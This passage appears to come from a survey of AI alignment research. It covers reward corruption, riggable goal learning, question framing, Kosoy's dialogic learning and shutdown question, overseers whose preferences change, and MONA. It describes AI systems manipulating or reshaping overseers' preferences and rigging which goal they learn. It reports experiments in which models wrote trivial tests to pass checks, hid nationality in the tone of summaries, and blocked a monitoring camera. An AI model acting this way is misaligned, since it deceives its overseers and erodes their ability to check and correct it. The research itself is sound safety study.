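The base distribution in this result is a uniform choice among states, not human behaviour. The result therefore requires honest ways of getting a high reward to greatly outnumber corrupt ones, regardless of how often people manipulate. This is plausible for the house robot if only the shower breaks its sensor. It is less plausible for a system that has to answer a very hard question, because there may be few correct answers and many ways to make a wrong one sound convincing.

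Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and received an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilizers received between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal tile, they received between 0.05 and 0.38, and the threshold given by the formula did worst. Most tiles had a reward of 0.1, so the grid didn't meet the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

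### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a high reward from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the learner can also observe the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

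They prove that a learner can discover all the true rewards if it can get feedback about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. In the second case, the majority is always right. Suppose a reviewer approves software after a flattering conversation with the system. If three people assess that conversation from separate situations, and the system can have corrupted at most one of them, at least two will assess it correctly.

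Methods that learn from a person's actions may have too few independent observations to outweigh the corrupt ones, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states that are easy to reach. Careful laboratory evaluations work better, provided that designers can keep the laboratory free of corruption. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources of feedback.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the feedback comes from, not what it is about. This assumption fits a broken sensor, but not a prejudice that three reviewers share about the same kind of software. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and systematic errors of judgment probably need different assumptions. Their learner must also be able to leave a corrupt state and collect feedback elsewhere, which is impossible if its only overseer's judgment has changed permanently.

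## Questions and advice that steer the overseer's answers

When a system asks people what its goal should be, their answers determine what counts as success, so the system gains by getting whichever answer is easiest to act on. It can do this without lying, by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. By contrast, when Everitt and colleagues' robot asks someone in the kitchen about the shower, the answer is either right or wrong, and the robot does best by finding out which.

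*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. One example is an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and earns an indirect reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### Which parent to ask

In their main example, a child has to choose between banking and medicine, and adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is the easier goal. A child who adopts it scores 10, while a child who adopts medicine scores 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what they believe about their parents:

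- *The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what.* Asking either parent reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process **uninfluenceable**.
- *Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other.* The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so no choice favours the easier goal on average. This process is **unriggable**.
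- *The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it.* The child picks a career by picking a parent. This process is **riggable**.

To state the definitions exactly, let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the process gives to goal *R* after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if each possible environment *μ* fixes its own probabilities for the goals, and the history only provides evidence about which environment is the real one:

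*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*), summed over all environments.

A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, the average goal the system expects to end up with is the same for every policy *π*. This average is Σ *P*(*h* | *π*) *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*, summed over histories *h* and goals *R*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If their answers only revealed a fact, banking would have to be the right goal in every environment where the mother says "banker", and medicine in every environment where the father says "doctor". Both can't be the right goal in this environment, so the child's choice of parent must partly determine which one is.

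### Paying for the easier goal

Now suppose the child knows what each parent will say and loses one point for asking the mother, whatever the goal turns out to be.

| | Value by the banking goal | Value by the medical goal | Goal the child adopts | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | medicine | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher under either goal. If the goal were fixed, the child would compare two numbers in the same column and ask the father. But the choice of parent also changes the goal, so the child compares numbers from different columns, the 9 in the first row and the 1 in the second, and asks the mother. An action that is worse under every candidate goal can therefore get the higher score.

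Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to sacrifice value when it maximizes its score. They also prove that, for every riggable process, there is some set of new goals that would lead the system to make such a choice, even if answers still selected among the goals in the same way. A riggable process that behaves well in testing may do so only because the goals in the test happened not to reward rigging.

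The researchers then trained a simple learning algorithm on a small grid. Money was to the north and a stethoscope to the south, with the father nearby on one side and the mother further away on the other. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say, and compared the ordinary learner with one built to pursue that goal.

Even when the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary learner walked over to ask her, because only her actual answer could set its goal to banking. It scored 9.5, while the other learner went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

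When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked. Its goal stayed an even mixture of banking and medicine, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that goal. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, when 0.9 was available. It didn't ask because it could predict an answer it would score badly on, but an overseer might regard a system that asks few questions as considerate or confident. A rule that it must ask before acting would prevent this, but the system could still choose whom to ask.

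These results show how such a learner fails but not how often real systems fail this way, because the researchers chose both the goals and the standard of correctness.

A system can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin flip decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded if white wins is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the system swaps. In the same way, a system that doesn't know whether a reviewer will approve its work could gain by swapping the labels on her two buttons, if rejected work is easier to produce.

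Armstrong and colleagues show that, if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has the same average goals as some uninfluenceable one. Someone could therefore describe the chess player's behaviour as honest learning about a different and sometimes very odd set of goals, but this doesn't make the behaviour any better. For the child with two independent parents, one of these goals is one and a half times the banking goal minus half the medical goal.

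### Asking what someone would have said

Their remedy is to tie the goal to an answer that the system can't affect. Suppose that someone tells a system to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope:

1. If the goal is the one that somebody wrote an hour ago, the system can only find out what it is.
2. If the goal is the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the system can write it itself.
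3. If the goal is the one that somebody *would have* written in the next hour had nobody switched the system on, the system can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note no longer tells it anything about its goal.

The third instruction works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, such as staying switched off or always asking the mother, and define the goal as what the process would have learned under that policy. The probability of each goal then depends only on the environment:

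*P*(*R* | *μ*) = Σ *P*(*h* | default policy, *μ*) *P*(*R* | *h*), summed over complete histories.

This is how the better learner on the grid worked.

The main drawback of ruling out rigging is lost flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which is itself hard. The researchers hope for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change.

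Another drawback is that nobody can check the system's estimate against the real answer, because in the third case nobody ever writes the letter. The remedy can also prevent good influence. The reviewer who was about to reject the payment software approved it after the system explained the numbered requests. If the goal depends on what she would have said without the system, it will be based on her mistaken rejection. Designers could choose a default policy that includes some explanation, but they would have to write it before they knew what she would misunderstand.

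### What wording does to an answer

The parents in the example give the same answer however the child words the question, but real people's answers often depend on the wording. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as resulting in 400 deaths, only 22% preferred it. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer had found in 1974 that witnesses gave higher estimates of a car's speed if the question contained "smashed" instead of "hit".

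Misleading questions from an AI can distort a person's memory more than those in a written survey, because the AI can respond to the answers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, some of them misleading. A chatbot produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey did. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to reinforce what witnesses said, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary assistant would affect memory.

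A system can also suggest an answer along with the question. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara had 410 people label texts on subjective matters, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. Those people often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They didn't work any faster, but they felt more confident. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models scored higher. A system trained on labels it had suggested would partly be learning from itself, and its overseers would report more confidence in the result.

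### Formal questions with plain explanations

In Kosoy's proposed *dialogic reinforcement learning*, a system learns mainly by asking questions. She wants to judge the system by comparing the value it obtains with the most anyone could obtain using the user's knowledge, including what the user knows about their values. By this standard, a question is supposed to reveal what the user already thinks. If it does, the learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and the system gains nothing by choosing a question that steers the user's answer.

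An exchange has four steps:

1. The system writes a question in a formal language. The question refers to a mathematical model of the world that covers the user's values, the exchange of questions and answers, and any process that might manipulate the user.
2. It adds an *annotation*, which explains the question in ordinary language and argues that the explanation is accurate.
3. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation.
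4. If the annotation is acceptable and the user knows the answer, the user gives it.

For the payment software, the formal question might be "What is the expected number of payments that never arrive, averaged over every way the bank might use the program?" The annotation could be "How many payments a year do you think this program would lose?" Once the system and the reviewer agree on what a lost payment is, later questions can use the term. The two gradually build a shared language for questions she could not have understood at the start.

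Kosoy wants the scheme to work even with users who refuse to answer, change their minds or contradict themselves. When users contradict themselves, the system explains the contradiction and asks them to resolve it. This is sensible, but it also gives the system a chance to steer their answers. Suppose a reviewer has said both that speed is worth a few lost payments and that no payment should ever go missing. The reviewer could give up either claim, but an explanation that dwells on customers angry about lost payments will make the first claim harder to keep.

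The system can also predict the user's answer instead of asking a question that might harm them, but the result then depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### How rare are malicious questions?

Kosoy warns that questions can serve as an "attack vector". Her main defence is to quantilize them, which limits how much more likely any question can become than under some base distribution. This defence rests on the assumption that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one.

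A rough calculation shows how large the difference has to be. Let *u* be the share of questions in the base distribution that are useful, and *m* the share that are malicious. If the system ranks questions well, it can pick from the top fraction *u* and nearly always ask something useful. The chance that a question is malicious is then at most *m*/*u*, so a user is safe if they answer far fewer than *u*/*m* questions in total.

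| Useful questions | Malicious questions | Highest risk per question | Number of questions (*u*/*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

In the first row, a user who answers 1,000 questions runs a risk of at most 10%. The last row is worrying for difficult work, because useful questions become rarer as the subject gets harder, and there is no reason for malicious ones to become rarer at the same rate. Kosoy expects the system to learn over time which questions do damage and to keep further away from them, so the risk per question could fall, but the system has to ask the early questions before it has learned this.

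The assumption seems plausible if a malicious question is one that permanently damages the user's judgment, because very few of the questions people hear in their lives do this. It is much less plausible for questions that only bias an answer. People often ask leading questions without meaning to, so these can't be rare in any base distribution drawn from human behaviour. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, training on user feedback also produced manipulative behaviour within a few rounds, which suggests that at least some manipulation takes little optimization to find.

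Kosoy has proposed a small formal version of the problem as a research topic. In each round, the system either takes an action, which earns a reward and ends the game, or asks an annotated question. If the question is *good*, the system receives the user's true estimate of some quantity. If it is *bad*, the system gets no answer. If it is *ugly*, the game ends with no reward. The task is to find assumptions under which the system asks few questions and still does nearly as well as if it knew the user's beliefs.

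Suppose one of two plans is worth 1 and the other 0.9, and the system doesn't know which is which. Picking at random gives 0.95 on average. Asking gives 1 − *r*, where *r* is the chance that the question is ugly, so the system should ask only if *r* is below 5%. If the worse plan is worth nothing, picking at random gives 0.5 on average, and the system should ask as long as *r* is below 50%. The system weighs the danger of each question against its benefit. The child with the two parents has no such reason to hold back, because an answer obtained by rigging counts in full towards the child's score.

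But this game doesn't model framing. A question's wording determines only whether it is good, bad or ugly, and a good question always gets the user's true estimate. A question that moves the reviewer's estimate from two lost payments a year to six is none of the three. Any theorem about this game wouldn't cover such questions, unless someone first showed that an annotation the user accepts can't shift the answer.

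### Counter-arguments, censorship and a way to stop

An annotation can misdescribe the formal question. To address this, Kosoy borrows from debate and has the system write a second text to refute the annotation. For example, if the annotation mentions lost payments but the formal question counts only lost payments above £1,000, the system can point this out in the second text, and the user can reject the annotation.

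This defence protects accuracy but does not ensure neutral wording. "How many payments in 1,000 will arrive?" and "How many payments in 1,000 will disappear?" can both be accurate annotations of the same formal question, because the answer to one can be computed from the answer to the other. An opponent who may only dispute the translation has no grounds to object to either, although Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that people may judge the software differently depending on which one they read.

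The user can also ask the system questions, and some answers could corrupt them. For example, a detailed description of what the world might look like in 30 years could contain corrupting arguments or images. Kosoy suggests two protections. The system could send only small amounts of information, as low-bandwidth oversight does in amplification. Or designers could give it enough prior knowledge to recognize the danger, so that it refuses to answer or removes part of the description and tells the user it has done so.

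Both approaches have drawbacks. A short answer may be too short to be useful. A system that removes parts of an answer to protect the user decides what the user sees, and an overseer who can't look at a removed passage can't tell whether it was dangerous or just inconvenient.

She has also described a variant with a built-in question that triggers a shutdown. The system starts with a small probability for a hypothesis she calls *universe W*, roughly that all the system's assumptions are wrong and that it should shut down at once. The designers assume that the user understands the question "W?" without any annotation. Even if nobody asks the question, the system shuts down as soon as it assigns a high enough probability to the user answering "yes" at some future point when the user is uncorrupted.

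The word "uncorrupted" creates a loophole, because the system could carry on running if it came to believe that nearly every future in which the user says "yes" is corrupt. Kosoy closes the loophole by making corrupt futures also count in favour of shutting down. The system should also raise the probability of W when it notices a clear pattern that contradicts what its designers told it to assume.

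This doesn't help if the user would say "yes" only after a catastrophe. Kosoy accepts this, and says that the question makes an almost safe system harder to break but doesn't provide safety by itself. The question also depends on the system's predictions of the user, and a system that predicts the user very badly could get this answer wrong along with the others.

One reader objected that the design has many parts and could use a proof that they all follow from one formal question. Kosoy replied that most of the parts reflect particular assumptions about the user. She included quantilization, counter-arguments and censorship because she assumes that only a small fraction of possible inputs can manipulate the user, so all three are weaker if that fraction isn't small.

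### Advice that changes behaviour for good

A system can learn what people want by watching them, but people can only show preferences they are able to satisfy. In Kosoy's example, someone declines a $100 bet on a game of chess against Garry Kasparov because they would lose. A system watching them can't tell whether they are afraid of losing, dislike chess or don't want the money.

In her proposal, *learning by teaching*, the system helps people and observes how they use the help. One person, the operator, acts, and another, the advisor, makes suggestions. The system can choose not to intervene, take the advisor's place or take the operator's place. If the operator permanently changes their behaviour after receiving advice, the system infers that the advice was useful.

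Giving the operator advice works well when the advice is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the operator has diagrams of two networks and wants to match up their points so that the connections are the same. The operator may never manage it alone, so a system that only watched might not discover what the task was. A system that gives advice can guess the task, suggest a matching and see whether the operator adopts it.

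Judging advice by whether it permanently changes the overseer's behaviour is unreliable when nobody can easily check the advice, because corruption can also change behaviour permanently. If a flattering message leads a finance manager to approve every payment from then on, this test would rate the flattery as excellent advice.

Kosoy instead relies on delegation for protection, so the system gives only advice that a human advisor might have given. As with the diary, this leaves room for one-sided advice. Suppose there are five arguments on each side, and a human advisor mentions each independently with a probability of one half. The advisor will then give all five arguments in favour and none of those against about once in 1,000 conversations. Because the advisor would occasionally do this, a rule against things the advisor would never say allows the system to do it every time. Quantilizing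 the advice with *q* = 0.1 would limit this to about 1% of conversations.

Kosoy's further defence uses debate, but only as an assumption about people. Nobody has to hold one. She compares three things that a system might assume about the person it learns from:

- In ordinary learning from demonstrations, the person acts nearly as well as possible by their own values.
- In the first version of learning by teaching, the person does so when they receive the best possible advice.
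- In the version with debate, the person does so after hearing two advisers, at least one of whom gives the best possible advice.

Suppose a shopkeeper hears five arguments for opening on Sundays and starts doing so. A system that makes the third assumption has to consider what she would have done if she had also heard about the staff costs. If she would have stayed closed, her decision to open is poor evidence of what she wants, and the system shouldn't treat the advice as a success.

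The assumption is demanding, given that judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were still wrong 30% of the time after hearing both sides. Kosoy thinks the word "optimal" could probably be dropped, so that the system guarantees only the level of performance people actually reach after a debate. That would make the assumption more plausible but weaken the guarantee. The system also has to predict the imaginary debate correctly, including the best reply to its own advice.

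### Can one system replace two?

Kosoy makes a broader claim, which is that for any scheme with several AI systems there is a scheme with only one that works about as well, at least qualitatively. Her sketch of a proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a scheme with several systems, such as debate, is safe and effective under certain assumptions.
2. Build a single system that starts out believing those assumptions.
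3. This system can work out that imitating the whole debate would lead to a good result. It will do something else only if, under the same assumptions, that leads to an even better one.

This is convincing as a statement about what theorems can show. A single system can play both debaters, so if the assumptions are true, it can't do worse than the debate, given enough computing power to work through the alternatives.

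Problems arise when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Suppose they imply that a debate is worth 0.90 and a short private message to the judge is worth 0.95. The single system then sends the message. If private messages mislead people more easily than assumed, the message's true value may be only 0.4. The debate would still have delivered 0.90, because its rules don't let the debaters send private messages, even if they seem better. The single system searches for the option with the highest value under its assumptions, so it is likely to find options whose value is overestimated.

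The second step also assumes that designers can give a powerful system a precise set of beliefs about people and have it use those beliefs to pursue the intended goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and debate is meant for designers who can't. A designer who already had Kosoy's single system would not need the second debater, but would first have to write a correct and complete description of how people respond to arguments.

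## Overseers whose preferences change through repeated interaction

Even a complete description of how an overseer responds to arguments can go out of date, because months of work with a system may change what the overseer wants. The reviewer of the bank's payment software might at first want an explanation for every lost payment. After a year of quick, pleasant summaries from the system, she might sincerely think that a few lost payments don't matter.

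Showing her the log would correct a false belief, but it would not undo this change, and asking her again would produce the same answer. Her verdicts are still informative, because she still rejects a program that loses thousands of payments. But she now judges software by a different standard from the one the bank relied on when it hired her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it might have horrified her when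 she gave the original instruction.

### One person, several reward functions

The usual mathematical model of a learner has a single reward function, which gives every event one score. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has these parts:

- *s* is the state of the outside world, such as which programs are waiting for review.
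- θ (theta) is the person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *a* is the system's action.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new cognitive state θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person would give this event if they were in cognitive state θ.

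Every event therefore has several scores, including scores from reward functions the person didn't have at the time. This is realistic, because people have views about how others should treat them when they are drunk, tired or in love. If one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which scores count.

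Treating θ as part of the state of the world does not avoid the decision. The obvious way to score an event is then to use the preferences the person has at that moment, which is itself an unsafe choice.

### Two rounds of review

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. In each round, the system attaches either the full test results or a short summary to a program. The reviewer starts out thorough, but reading her first summary makes her permanently quick. While thorough, she scores full results at 5 and a summary at 1, whether she will be thorough or quick when she receives them. Once quick, she scores full results at 2 and a summary at 8.

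| Round 1, round 2 | Scored by her initial self | Scored by her self at the time | Scored by her final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, full | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| full, summary | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| summary, full | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| summary, summary | 2 | 9 | 16 |

A system that follows the overseer's initial preferences sends full results twice, while one that follows her final preferences sends two summaries, because the quick reviewer she has become rates them highly in hindsight. If we score each round by her preferences at the time, full results total 10 and summaries total 9.

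That narrow win disappears with a third round. Three sets of full results score 15, while three summaries score 1 + 8 + 8 = 17. The reviewer's preferences are the same as before, but the system now plans far enough ahead that the later gains from changing them outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person can be better satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be (8 rather than 5 in the example), a system that plans far enough ahead and scores each moment by the person's feelings at the time will always bring about the change.

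Adding 1 to 8 also assumes that the thorough reviewer and the quick one use the same scale. The thorough reviewer could prevent the change by scoring a summary at −2, which lowers the total for three summaries to 14. But if the quick reviewer then raised her score for a summary to 9, the total would be 16 and summaries would win again. Carroll and colleagues point out that these adjustments have no natural stopping point.

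### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the two rounds of review, assuming that without the system the reviewer would receive full results automatically and stay thorough.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | her self at each moment | full results | rewards changing her if the system plans further ahead |
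| Final reward | her self at the end | summaries | rewards any change that makes her easier to please |
| Initial reward | her self at the start | full results | can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the self she would have been without the system | full results | gives up on helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | her self at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | full results | may leave the system almost nothing to do |
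| Myopic reward | her self now, one round at a time | full results | allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | one self that the designers pick | depends on their pick | designers have to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | every self she could become, each with a veto | full results | may forbid everything except doing nothing |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over a long period come close to real-time reward. The standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them and being affected by them. Training a model of what someone wants and then optimizing a system against that model for a long time resembles initial reward.

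The safety of initial reward depends on when the designers record the reviewer's preferences. Once they have recorded them, the system gains nothing from changing her preferences, because it will ignore any change. But if they record them after she has started reviewing quickly, the system will keep her that way, and if she began to care about details again, it would try to make her stop. Updating the record every year may not help, because each year she repeats that she likes summaries.

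A system can also change people while serving their original wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but writing poetry would make him hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

### Same numbers, different story

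In the two-round example, the change looks bad, and most of the objectives prevent it. Suppose instead that the reviewer has always checked code by hand and dislikes automatic checking tools. She scores a report for checking by hand at 5 and an automatic check at 1. After using the tool, she sees how much it catches, and her scores become 2 and 8. Many people would want the system to introduce the tool in this case, although the scores are the same as in the earlier example.

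Carroll and colleagues compare two examples. In the first, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then want more conspiracy theories. In the second, an AI personal trainer can push Diana to exercise, and she will later be glad it did. The two examples have the same mathematical structure, so any formula that uses only that structure must give the same result for both. Someone who wants to protect Bob and encourage Diana has to add a judgment about which changes are good.

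Their ParetoUD objective (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") tries to avoid this judgment. A plan is acceptable only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. The system picks an acceptable plan such that any other acceptable plan that is better for some versions is worse for others. This protects the thorough reviewer from summaries, but it also means that the reviewer who dislikes automatic tools never gets one, because her present self can veto it.

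Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and deliberately awkward, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The reviewer might also say on her first day, "Don't let me become careless," but the model has no direct way to represent this request, because its reward functions score events in the world and not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

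### A game between selves

Kosoy's model treats each version of the person as a separate player in a game, rather than combining the scores into a total. The self in each state *s* controls what happens there and has its own reward function, *r*(*s*, *t*), which gives the value it assigns to every state *t*, including *s*. The learner should then converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, an arrangement in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

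In the simplest version, each time the learner visits a state, it finds out how the self there values all the states it has visited before. Alternatively, it may ask about only one of them. Regret measures how far the learner is from an equilibrium. Kosoy finds this more elegant than her earlier models, in which a state was either corrupt or not, or corrupt to some degree. This model treats the quick reviewer as a player with different interests, so nobody has to label her as corrupt.

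To find the equilibrium in the three-round review, start with the last round:

1. A quick reviewer would choose a summary, which she scores at 8 instead of 2. A thorough one would choose full results, at 5 instead of 1.
2. In the round before, the thorough reviewer knows that a summary now would hand the last round to a quick reviewer, who would choose another summary. By her own scores, that is worth 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 5 + 5 = 10 for full results.
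3. The same reasoning applies in the opening round, so she chooses full results throughout.

Unlike the result under real-time reward, this result doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The quick reviewer's enthusiasm for summaries gives the system no reason to create her, because the thorough reviewer makes the decision and doesn't count that enthusiasm. The game also never adds one self's scores to another's, so the scores don't need a common scale.

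But in the equilibrium, whichever self is present has control. If a fault in the bank's computers hid the full results for one day and the reviewer read a summary instead, she would become quick and get summaries from then on. Nothing in the game implies that her old standard was better. In this equilibrium, the reviewer would also never get the automatic checking tool, because the self who dislikes it controls the decision.

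There can also be several equilibria. Suppose a reviewer works alternately on two teams and takes on each team's priorities while she is there. Each day she can do a favour for the other team, which lowers her current self's utility by 1 and raises the other self's by 3. If neither self expects favours, doing none is an equilibrium. If one refusal would end the favours for good, doing them every day is also an equilibrium, as long as both selves care enough about the future. The second equilibrium is better for both selves, but a learner that is only required to reach an equilibrium could end up in either. Kosoy notes that when all the selves want the same thing, this problem disappears and the equilibrium is the best plan overall.

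### Users who change their minds

People's beliefs can also change in ways that no rule of rational learning describes. Kosoy calls such users *fickle* and extends the game to them by giving every possible history of the interaction its own player. Each player judges the system's plan by the reward function and beliefs that the user has at that point. Regret is the total loss, relative to the equilibrium, of the players whose histories actually occur, with each loss measured by that player's own reward function and beliefs.

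Users can have expectations about their own future beliefs. If a reviewer thinks on Friday evening that she will judge better after a weekend's rest, the system has a reason to wait until Monday before doing anything irreversible. It also has a reason to ask her before her 40th review if she expects to be worn down by then.

The extension also distinguishes two ways a person's stated values can change. Kosoy calls a change legitimate if the reviewer is unsure what she values and learns more about it, and illegitimate if her reward function itself changes. In equilibrium, the system has an incentive to encourage legitimate changes, because they help it serve the reviewer's current self, and to avoid illegitimate ones, because a future self with other goals would work against the current one.

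This separates legitimate from illegitimate changes, which the other objectives don't do, but the system still has to tell them apart. If the reviewer says "I've realized that speed matters more than I thought," she may have discovered something about her existing values or changed them, and she may not know which. The system has to rely on its assumptions about how people discover their values. Counting every real change of values as illegitimate also seems too strict, because it would give a system a reason to hold back a young reviewer who would otherwise have matured.

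Kosoy identifies a different weakness. The guarantee holds only if the system can model the user's beliefs accurately. A system of middling ability might be able to do great damage without understanding the user well enough to know that it shouldn't. She therefore adds a second requirement, which she calls low *dangerousness*. It compares two histories:

1. A safe default policy runs until some event, such as the arrival of a better system, and from then on everything goes as well as it can by the user's lights.
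2. The learner runs until the same event, and from then on everything again goes as well as it can.

Dangerousness is the value of the first history minus the value of the second. If the first is worth 0.9 and the second 0.6, because the learner has spoiled opportunities that the better system could have used, the learner's dangerousness is 0.3. If the difference is zero or less, running the learner has done no harm on balance.

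For a fickle user, the calculation breaks the loss into small steps and scores each one by the user's preferences at that moment, so a slow decline could look harmless. If a reviewer relaxes her standard slightly every week, she may see little wrong with each new step, even though a year earlier she would have objected to the total change.

Kosoy thinks a learner might achieve low dangerousness by acting only on what it can verify about the user's beliefs, for example by checking whether it can predict the user's answers to a random sample of questions. But she acknowledges that this conflicts with using debate, because even a system that is certain how a user will answer a question can't be sure that no counter-argument would change the answer.

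### Rewarding one step at a time

A practical defence is to avoid rewarding the system later for a change it causes in the overseer now. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a message that makes the overseer more lenient today gets credit for the approvals she gives next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. She makes this forecast without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to her in advance.

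In the three-round review, ordinary training on the reviewer's approval leads the system to send summaries. Under this method, it sends full results each time, because the thorough reviewer scores them higher and it gets no reward for any enthusiasm she might develop later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored well and failed on a separate set of proper tests. With one-step training, the measured score was lower but the programs were better.
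- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, with gloomier wording for an English applicant than for an otherwise identical Welsh one. One-step training did not.
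- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With long-range planning, it blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in for a double reward. With one-step planning, it pushed in one.

The programming task comes closest to corrupting an overseer, because an early action weakens a later check. But no human took part in any of these experiments, and nobody's preferences changed.

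Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval at the current step. A flattering answer that wins approval immediately earns as much reward as before. This incentive can also change the overseer slowly. Suppose the system shortens its report each week by one line that the reviewer rarely reads, and this pleases her each time. Each cut earns approval by itself, so one-step training encourages all of them, and after a year she may have stopped checking.

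The protection also fails if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the decision, and approval was based on how well the copy did. The trained model learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who waits to see what works before approving would bring back the same problem.

The method reduces performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players at first took for a mistake. A system that learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025. Shorter planning is also not always safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins clicks now but loses trust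 later, so a recommender that plans further ahead has a stronger incentive to avoid it.

### Ignoring gains that come through preferences

A system that plans far ahead can still gain nothing from changing a person if its score leaves out the effects of that change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by influencing it deliberately. A person's preferences are an example. The system evaluates a plan by what it would achieve if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action.

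In the reviewer example, the scores are calculated as if she stayed thorough whatever the system sent. Sending three summaries then scores 3 instead of 17, and sending full results scores 15.

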